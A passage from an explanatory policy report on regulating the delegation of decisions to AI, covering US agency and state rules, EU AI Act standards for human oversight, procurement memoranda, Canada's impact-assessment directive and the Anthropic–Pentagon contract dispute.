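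Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for consent, and it specifies what kind of person must review the refusal. But it sets no minimum time for the review, so a physician with the right expertise could still approve refusals in seconds, as the patients in the Cigna case allege its doctors did. In late 2024 the administrators proposed further rules on insurers' use of AI, then left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

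### California's rules from January 2027

California's privacy agency has written the most detailed American rules on automated decisions by private companies. Rijo reports that the state approved them in September 2025 and that the duties apply from 1 January 2027, so in late 2026 there is no enforcement record. The rules cover important decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses will have to tell people about the technology before using it on them and explain the outcome on request. They will often have to let people opt out too, but they can usually avoid this by offering an appeal to a human who has the power to reverse the decision.

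The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules would therefore cover a lender whose employee merely clicks "confirm." These requirements are roughly the same as those in the European authorities' guidelines, but they are in a binding regulation.

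An earlier draft of the rules also covered software that substantially helps a human decide, but the agency dropped this after businesses objected. A company can therefore avoid the rules by keeping a competent reviewer, even if the software strongly influences her. The rules also don't apply to government bodies, so they wouldn't help claimants at the benefits office. California has separate rules against discrimination by automated hiring systems, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists them among recent state measures. These rules address unfair results and can apply even when a human makes the final choice.

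### General consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has much broader power. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices in most industries without needing a statute that mentions AI. In 2023 it used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Staff followed some of them around the shop or told them to leave. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

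In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands mainly concern the companies' safety and privacy practices and have little to do with whether a caseworker reads a file, but they show that an agency can use an old consumer law to investigate leading AI developers without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law.

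### When regulators approve the delegation

Regulators can also use these powers to speed up delegation to AI. In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Supervision loosens as the system treats more patients, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

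This design has many strengths. The state has set the stages in advance and made the delegation public, whereas the benefits office delegated gradually without planning to. Someone with acne may also get treatment sooner, and the treatments are fairly low-risk.

But a few hundred cases can reveal only fairly common mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a serious error for one patient in 100, errors are independent, and the physician catches them all. The chance of seeing no errors is about 37% after 100 patients and below 1% after 500. If the AI instead makes a serious error for one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 500 patients is about 61%. The physician would then move to weekly samples, wrongly reassured by a clean record. This may be acceptable for acne cream, but the same review would be a poor model for riskier drugs.

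Medicare's administrators have also promoted automation. They designed a six-year trial, starting in January 2026, in which private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments in six states. Clinicians must make the final decision on any refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save. An agency can therefore require insurers to consider each patient individually while giving its own contractors a reason to refuse more care. Before complaining to a regulator about delegation to AI, it helps to check whether the regulator wants that delegation to succeed.

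### Old statutes after *Loper Bright*

American agencies also face a legal limit on how far they can stretch old statutes. From 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal judges accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

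Suppose the FTC issued a rule declaring it "unfair" to refuse anyone a loan unless a human had read the application. Before 2024, the agency could have argued that this was one reasonable reading of a vague word, but now it would have to convince a judge that its reading was the best one. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to settle matters of great economic and political importance.

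*Loper Bright* leaves other powers largely intact. Congress can still give an agency discretion explicitly, and judges then check mainly whether the agency stayed within the limits. Congress did this for Medicare when it told the government to set standards for the private plans by regulation, so those rules are fairly safe. Inspections are also less exposed to legal challenge than ambitious new rules, since an examiner who asks a bank how it tests its software isn't relying on a new reading of the law. California's rules depend mainly on state law, under which voters specifically told the privacy agency to regulate automated decisions. In Europe, the judges in *SCHUFA* read the law more broadly than the regulator had.

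### Staff and budgets

Even a clear power achieves little if regulators lack the time to use it, and the Uber case alone occupied two national authorities for years. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that rising numbers of complaints, partly driven by AI, were stretching regulators. Rijo also cites board figures showing that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of cases from 2018 to 2023. Many complaints deserve no fine, and a warning can be enough, but a company could reasonably conclude that it was unlikely to be fined.

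Political leadership matters as much as money. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged bank regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. An examiner who finds a serious problem may have little power to get it fixed if her superiors have raised the threshold for criticism. Agencies also need people who can test AI models, and those people can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. Without them, an agency will tend to rely on the company's own tests or on technical standards that others wrote.

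## The case for technical standards

A standards body's committee drafts a specification, such as the steps for testing a medical device, and its members approve it by vote. Companies can normally choose whether to follow it, but they have less freedom to ignore it once other institutions rely on it. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. Insurers may charge more to companies that lack a certificate, and buyers may write the standard into contracts.

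Courts often treat compliance with a technical standard as evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), American judges held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the judges said an entire industry could be careless.

Standards have an advantage over courts and regulators because they can change a product before anyone uses it. If a company sells its risk-scoring tool to fifty benefits offices, a standard that makes the company redesign the caseworker's screen would change the tool in all fifty, while a lawsuit may affect one office years later.

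### From a request in Brussels to a presumption

The most detailed rules in the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. But the Act doesn't say how a developer would show that a caseworker can do any of this.

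That is the job of a harmonised standard. The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process with a request. The current one, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. It has only two sentences on human oversight, and the second just requires the drafters to cover every element of Article 14, so a committee has to work out almost all the substance.

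The request goes to CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees from 34 countries. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts by consensus. Seven European Commission officials follow its work, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The officials comment on drafts and explain the law, but they can't vote and don't write the text.

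A finished draft goes to a public enquiry and then normally to a formal vote. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip this vote if the enquiry went well. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. If the vote were skipped, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, so a standard could be published with a flaw that a commenter had correctly identified.

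Finally, the Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must start by assuming that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can still prove compliance another way, but this is more expensive and less certain. Providers of benefits software carry out their own conformity assessments, so in practice the standard becomes their checklist.

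### What the human oversight draft covers

JTC 21 originally planned to cover human oversight in the same standard as logging and transparency, but later moved it to a separate document, which opened for comment in Germany in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the English edition from the German standards body, sorts oversight measures into three kinds: retrospective review, where someone checks results afterwards; alert-triggered intervention, where a person steps in when the system raises a warning; and continuous monitoring, where someone watches throughout.

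Under the draft, the choice of measure depends on risk scenarios and on how quickly a person would have to react. The draft also has clauses on overload, testing for automation bias, and the functions that let a designated person disregard, override or reverse an output. For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, it adds clauses on reviewers' competence and independence.

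A developer of benefits software might meet the clause on automation bias by planting errors in test files and counting how many the caseworkers catch. In the benefits office in the opening example, caseworkers had to write a justification only when they disagreed with the score. A good test should expose design flaws like this, though much will depend on the final wording and how the committee responds to comments.

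The companion draft on logging could also help. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) would require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Where harm can't be undone, the logs would have to last until someone can identify the harm and trace it. The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights even when the person affected is unaware of it, which suits claimants who don't know a score exists. Logs could also give courts better evidence of how a system was working when it refused someone.

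### One area out of ten

CEN and CENELEC missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had by then cited one harmonised standard under the Act and that the rest were still in development. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, controls and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

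The other standards will come later, with publication planned for January 2027 for cybersecurity and 30 May 2027 for logging. The human oversight draft finished its German enquiry only this October. In the meantime, developers can use interim advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI agency, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* names the late standards as the main reason for the postponement. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or benefits, and from 2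 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Under the Act, that later date covers systems already on the market when the main rules begin. A benefits office that already uses a risk score may therefore have more than three and a half years before Article 14 applies, unless the supplier significantly changes the design.

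The Commission first proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards, with a deadline of December 2027 for stand-alone systems (Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* describes the mechanism). The final law uses fixed dates, which is an improvement, because otherwise a committee that includes the regulated companies could have delayed the rules by working slowly, even if no one meant to stall. Companies do have a reasonable interest in knowing how to comply before they have to. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels has only postponed the problem, and that if the remaining standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same pressure in 2027.

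### What companies use in the meantime

Two earlier documents are available. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system for AI. Under it, an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects what it finds, and an outside auditor can certify the system. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is free and has no certification. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

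The European Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because the two define "risk" differently. Under the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's rights, while ISO management standards generally define it in relation to an organisation's own objectives.

The difference matters for delegation. If a scoring tool wrongly refuses 200 claims worth €3,000 each, claimants lose €600,000. If only two of them sue and each case costs the supplier €10,000, the supplier loses €20,000. A company that looked only at its own exposure would see a small problem. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society, so a careful company would notice the larger loss, but a certificate doesn't show that the company gave that loss much weight.

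The NIST framework comes closer to addressing whether to delegate at all. It calls for organisations to decide whether a system's development or deployment should go ahead, and to have ways of switching it off. But it doesn't prescribe the decision, so an organisation that approves everything can still say it followed the framework.

Standards for AI agents are at an earlier stage. NIST began an initiative on them in early 2026, with work on security and on how an agent proves its identity and permissions. Permissions could be useful because they can stop an agent from issuing a refusal until a named person approves it, but the organisation would still choose which permissions to give. By October 2026, the European Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, on which most agents run. ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) covers oversight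 more broadly.

### Detail, reach and revision

Supporters of technical standards value their detail. A judge can rule that human review must be meaningful, but is poorly placed to specify how many planted errors a reviewer should catch or how the screen should display uncertainty. A standards committee that includes interface designers and statisticians can specify both. Its specification also saves small companies from working out for themselves what Article 14 requires.

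Standards also apply across borders more easily than court judgments. CEN and CENELEC members, including those from the UK and Turkey, which are outside the EU, must adopt a European standard unchanged as a national standard. The presumption of conformity applies only under EU law, but a supplier with customers in several countries may find it cheaper to build one version of its screen than two.

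The third advantage is that a committee can revise a specification without asking a legislature to reopen a statute, which should suit a technology that changes every few months. The European record so far is not encouraging. Forty-one months after making its first request in May 2023, the Commission had cited a standard for one of the ten areas. Any comments that JTC 21 leaves for the next version will add to the work.

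### Who wins on the committees

The best-known research on this question is *The New Global Rulers* (2011) by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. They surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about how private international bodies set standards for products and for financial reporting. Expertise and money helped companies influence the standards but weren't enough. Companies had the most influence when they heard about a proposal early and had a national organisation that could present a single position on their behalf.

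European companies had the advantage in product standards. A German company could work through DIN, which fitted well into the international system, while American companies belonged to a confusing collection of rival standards bodies and often learned of proposals too late. In financial reporting, the United States had the more centralised system, so American companies had the advantage. Büthe and Mattli mostly compared companies with other companies, so their findings are weaker evidence of how consumers or benefit claimants would do. But if large companies lose influence by arriving late, a claimants' association that first learns of a standard at the public enquiry has little chance of changing its basic design.

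Sources disagree about who takes part in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that companies and consultancies made up more than half of the committee. The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half. Both figures could be roughly right if some of the "independents" are consultants. This is hard to check because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the questionnaire covers only those who answered it.

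The number of seats a group holds is also a rough measure of its influence. The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting, and their average grants total about €4.2 million a year for all subjects, not just AI. The small business group runs the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. But a large AI company can assign several full-time employees to a single draft.

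The Commission replies that industry has the necessary expertise and will be the main user of the standards. It also rejects applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules, because they would exclude the companies that build AI. This justifies letting those companies take part, but it is a weak reason to keep participants' affiliations private.

### Reading and challenging a standard

Two judgments of the EU's highest court have made finished standards more public. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after stone under a Dublin youth centre swelled and damaged the building. The court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, so judges can interpret it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Commission had refused to give two non-profit groups copies of toy safety standards, partly because CEN sells them. The court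 ruled that the public interest in free access to the law required disclosure.

The Commission reads these rulings as covering only standards it has already cited, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential. It also argues that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. People therefore gain the legal right to read a standard only after the best time to influence it. ETUC, the trade union confederation, coordinates the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to open up the process, but the newsletter has to refer readers to their national standards body for details. DIN sells the human oversight draft from €105.20, although national bodies often let people read drafts online during an enquiry.

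Challenging a cited standard is also difficult. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. A claimants' association can't file such an objection, so it would have to persuade a government to do so or raise the issue in a lawsuit about something else.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November on a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, found no maladministration by the Commission and described its review of standards as meaningful. It also suggested ways to encourage more transparency. The Commission has separately proposed a new standardisation regulation, and Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the proposal's main elements.

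### Engineers and questions of rights

Some choices in a human oversight standard only look technical. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims a year, 5% of them wrongly, and caseworkers catch 80% of the errors before the letters go out. That leaves 100 people wrongly refused. An engineer can measure the share of errors caught, but whether 100 wrongful refusals a year is acceptable depends on what a society owes people who can't pay their rent.

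The Commission partly anticipated this objection. Its request requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights, and equality and children's rights organisations take part in JTC 21. The Commission also checks the result. Supporters can add that somebody has to choose a number, and that without a standard the supplier will choose it privately. That reply is fair, but it only works if the standard sets a number, and a committee that needs consensus may prefer to tell each developer to set its own.

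### Managing delegation or limiting it

These documents are almost entirely about how to manage delegation. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework sets a maximum share of decisions to automate. An office could use software for every claim and still comply by keeping good logs, testing its staff for automation bias, and reviewing a sample of refusals afterwards. A later section considers whether such oversight preserves real judgment. The European oversight draft has a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so its drafters evidently expect some systems to run too fast for anyone to step in.

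The EU process makes a limit especially unlikely. The request covers the duties of providers, but a different article makes the organisation using the system responsible for assigning competent, properly supported people to oversight. The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards also favours requirements about a product's design over requirements about a company's competence or resources. A rule on how many caseworkers an office must employ would fit badly with both. The benefits office lost its capacity for judgment mainly through targets and staff cuts, which a product standard can do little to change.

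Facial recognition comes closest to being an exception. The AI Act generally forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric system until two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the oversight draft has a clause on technically preventing unreviewed results. But the legislature set that limit, and the committee is only working out how to build it into the product. Article 14 does not similarly require a person to read a benefits claim before the office refuses it.

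## The case for government purchasing rules

A product standard can do little about an office's targets and staff cuts, but the office often settles those while choosing software. Suppose a benefits office invites bids for a scoring tool that will cut handling time by 80%. If a caseworker currently spends 30 minutes on a claim, the target leaves six minutes. Before picking a supplier, the office has decided how closely anyone will read a file, though it probably thinks of this as an efficiency target.

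Supporters of purchasing rules think the best time to intervene is before a government office signs a contract. The office can then demand access to the system, useful logs, a working override and a way to leave the contract, and a supplier that wants the sale has a reason to agree. None of this takes a lawsuit or a new statute. Purchasing rules would also affect a lot of software. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) cites a US senator's 2023 statement that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. Experts think the share is higher in state and local government.

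### Making policy without noticing

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies make policy when they buy machine-learning systems and mostly don't realise it. Somebody has to choose what the software predicts, which data it learns from, how many false alarms are acceptable and what staff see on the screen. Suppose a fraud tool that flags every claim scoring above 80 catches 60 of 100 fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 200 honest people. Lowering the threshold to 60 catches 85 but wrongly flags 900. Choosing between these thresholds is a decision about how the state should treat its citizens, but the agency may just accept the supplier's default.

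If a US agency wrote that threshold into a regulation, it would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, but federal law exempts contracts from this procedure. Purchasing law mainly covers price, competition and fair bidding, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge the result.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, the sentencing software in the *Loomis* case. Wisconsin said COMPAS compared each offender with a group of the same gender. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyers conceded that using gender this way raised "a serious constitutional question". But they advised against hearing the case, partly because nobody could tell how COMPAS took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about the software's use of gender, and they conclude that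 the state left the choice to the vendor.

They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve or how they would measure success. Some may have known more than they released, since many of the courts in the study claimed an exemption. But an agency that never recorded its software's purpose will struggle to check whether the software achieves it.

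Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat these purchases as policymaking, with expert advice, public involvement and published reasons. They also recommend "contestable design", software that shows staff the value judgments built into it and lets them question and adjust it. For expertise, they suggest shared teams like the US Digital Service and 18F, two groups of technologists inside the federal government. In 2025 the Trump administration made the US Digital Service part of DOGE and closed 18F.

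A full public process for every purchase would be slow, and agencies would have a reason to split large purchases into small ones to avoid it. Mulligan and Bamberger would reserve it for design choices that embed policy, such as those that restrict an agency's future discretion. The fraud threshold would probably qualify, but a tool for sorting the office's post probably wouldn't.

### One purchase, from specification to renewal

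The benefits office can keep or lose control at each stage of a purchase. In the specification, it could ask for a tool that helps caseworkers find missing documents, which would leave the decision with the caseworkers. If it instead asks for a score and a recommended outcome, it has already moved part of the decision to the software.

The office should next test the product, while it still has experienced caseworkers. A supplier will demonstrate its product on cases that suit it, so the office learns more by running the product on a few hundred of its own old files, including unusual ones, and comparing the results with what experienced caseworkers decided.

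The contract then settles four things that are hard to add later:

- **Inspection.** The office needs a right to test the system and to give claimants the factors behind a decision. Houston's school district had no such access to its teacher-scoring software.
- **Override.** Caseworkers should be able to depart from the score as easily as they accept it, with no extra form to fill in.
- **Logs.** The system should record what the caseworker saw, how long the file was open and whether she changed the outcome, so that a manager or judge can check the review.
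- **Exit.** The supplier should have to hand over the office's data in a usable format and help a successor take over.

After the office signs the contract, the supplier may still send an update that makes the system start drafting refusal letters. Unless the contract requires the supplier to give notice of such changes, the office may delegate this new task without deciding to.

At renewal, the exit terms determine how much bargaining power the office has. Suppose it pays $1 million a year and a rival offers a better system for $800,000. Over three years, staying would cost $3 million. Switching would cost $3.9 million, with $2.4 million going to the rival and $1.5 million to moving the data and retraining staff. The office will stay, and its supplier could raise the price to almost $1.3 million a year before leaving became cheaper. If good exit terms had cut the cost of moving to $300,000,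 switching would cost only $2.7 million. But no contract term can bring back caseworkers who left years ago, so an office that wants the option of returning to human decisions has to keep some caseworkers on staff.

### The US federal rules of 2024 and 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has issued two pairs of memoranda on AI. The first memo in each pair covers how agencies use AI, whether they built it or bought it, and the second covers purchases.

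The Biden administration's memorandum on AI use, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), set minimum practices for AI that affects people's safety or rights. Agencies had to follow them by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, so the original duties were in full effect for only about four months.

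OMB kept the basic approach in M-25-21. Agencies must still follow minimum practices or stop using the AI, this time within a year. The practices now apply to a single category of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used to decide federal benefits is high-impact. The main changes for testing, human oversight and appeal were as follows.

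| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in conditions close to real use; don't proceed unless the results show the benefits and control the risks | Kept, without the explicit instruction not to proceed |
| Independent review | By agency staff who did not help develop the system | Kept, inside the impact assessment |
| Later checks | Human review and new tests at least once a year | Testing and periodic human review "where feasible", with no fixed interval |
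| Discrimination | Separate testing and monitoring across groups; stop if the agency can't fix the problem | Separate practice dropped; the impact assessment and monitoring still cover civil rights |
| Human oversight | Identify the decisions AI may not make without additional human oversight | Provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Notice of a harmful decision | Tell the person that AI contributed to it | Dropped as a minimum practice |
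| Human review and appeal | For AI that affects rights, where practicable | Kept and extended to all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Choosing a human instead | Offer an opt-out where practicable, except in areas such as fraud detection | Dropped as a minimum practice |
| Accepting the risk | No signature required | Added: a named official signs |

The loss of notice may matter most for gradual delegation. A claimant can still seek human review, but she is less likely to do so, or to know what to challenge, if nobody tells her that software contributed to the refusal. The signature is an improvement because it gives investigators and journalists someone to ask.

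Agencies can't avoid the 2025 rules by adding a human reviewer, because M-25-21 states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. They can still argue that a score is only one factor and so isn't a "principal basis" for the decision. They can also run a pilot without the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration, although the memorandum sets no numerical limit on either.

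Both versions let an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Under the new policy, that officer must also promote AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a White House fact sheet describing these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The administration defends the change by saying that agencies had fallen behind, which the White House's *White House Releases New Policies on Federal Agency AI Use and Procurement* (2025) attributes largely to bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. That is a fair concern when claimants wait weeks for an answer. But the White House expects these officers to speed up adoption, which makes them an odd choice to decide when the safeguards don't apply.

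Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the new practices. Compliance is difficult to measure, partly because each agency must publish a summary of its waivers separately, so finding the total means collecting every agency's summary. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in the purchasing process to assess risk. An agency that waits until after the contract is signed has already lost much of its bargaining power.

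The purchasing memoranda changed less in substance, but the new one takes effect more slowly. Under M-24-18, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), agencies had to find existing contracts for AI that affected rights or safety and make them comply by December 2024. OMB also told agencies to require notice before a contractor added new AI features, which addresses the problem of unexpected updates. Its replacement, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to bids that agencies invited from 30 September 2025 and to renewals after that date. A long contract may therefore not be covered for years, although the agency must still follow the rules on use. M-25-22 keeps the protections against dependence on one vendor and the ban on training commercial AI with non-public agency data unless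 the agency agrees. In it, OMB also tells agencies to favour American AI.

### The contract clause of 2026

Agencies write these policies into contracts through standard clauses. The General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts many federal agencies use to buy goods and services, proposed one for AI in March 2026. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explains that the draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, whatever the supplier's commercial licence allowed. Under that draft, a company that sold a tool for summarising claims could not have stopped an agency from using it to refuse claims.

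Contractors objected, and GSA published a much narrower version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new licence covers only the purposes in the contract. Suppliers must follow the "unbiased AI principles" from a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in AI, but they don't have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring describe no provision on who reviews decisions about citizens. The clause was still a proposal when comments closed on 3 August. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several of the changes but asked GSA to clarify the clause's scope, narrow its provisions on data and intellectual property, and phase in the requirements.

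### Canada's four levels

Canada's rule is older and more specific about when a human has to decide. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production. This is a questionnaire about the system's effects on rights, health and economic interests, and about how long those effects last and whether the department can reverse them. The score puts the system at one of four levels:

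- **Level 1** (up to 25%): little or no impact, easily reversed. The system may decide without direct human involvement.
- **Level 2** (26–50%): moderate and probably short-term impact. The system may still decide alone, but the department needs a review by at least one outside expert.
- **Level 3** (51–75%): high impact that is difficult to reverse. People must step in at set points, and a human must make the final decision.
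- **Level 4** (above 75%): very high or irreversible impact. The human requirements are the same as at level 3.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so a department can't avoid the rules by calling its software an assistant. The rules also affect suppliers because, according to the law firm Osler, they provide for audits and require the government to release custom code that it owns, with some exceptions.

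Canada therefore requires a human decision in cases where M-25-21 leaves an American agency to judge what oversight is suitable. But this requirement depends on the score, which the department calculates itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. For questions about risk, this seems to reward ignorance. A system that would score 54% if the department knew how its supplier had built it might score 48% because two answers are unknown. It would then drop from level 3 to level 2, and no human would have to make the final decision. Publication helps because outsiders can challenge a doubtful answer if they notice it.

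### Anthropic and the Pentagon

So far the buyer has been the one that might insist on limits. But in early 2026 a seller, the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set limits on its customer, the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. In early March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's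 products removed within 180 days. The government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. A military that relies on a system doesn't want the supplier to restrict it during an operation. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials and the law, rather than a private company, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. The benefits office has a similar interest in controlling the software it depends on.

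Anthropic replies that the government punished it for refusing a contract term. A buyer can reject a seller's conditions and go elsewhere, but this designation also stopped the department from letting its contractors build Claude into the department's systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company as arguing that such a power over contractors is "virtually unchecked" if the government needs no evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

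The courts have split, partly because the government made two designations under different laws. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. Anthropic argues that this decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on the other designation, Bot Mutiny reports.

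On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands for now.

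The dispute is good evidence that purchasing power can remove limits on delegation as well as impose them. OMB's purchasing memoranda exclude AI for national security systems, so the supplier's terms were one of the few outside restrictions here. The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, but it can rewrite it. A benefits ministry that wanted faster refusals could likewise use its contracts to forbid a supplier from slowing them down. Military contracts are unusual, though, and GSA gave up a very similar licence for civilian agencies after contractors complained.

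### What a contract can't reach

If an agency's own staff build a scoring tool from a freely available model, there is no seller for a contract to bind, so any protection has to come from rules on use, such as M-25-21 or Canada's directive. Some officials can use AI without a new purchase, as Justin Fox did at the National Endowment for the Humanities when he pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT. M-25-22 also leaves out AI that a contractor uses incidentally and common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor. These exemptions save a lot of pointless paperwork, but a caseworker could use the assistant in her word processor to draft a refusal. In local government, Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* warns that some AI proposals may bypass the usual bidding process, which is when someone would check them.

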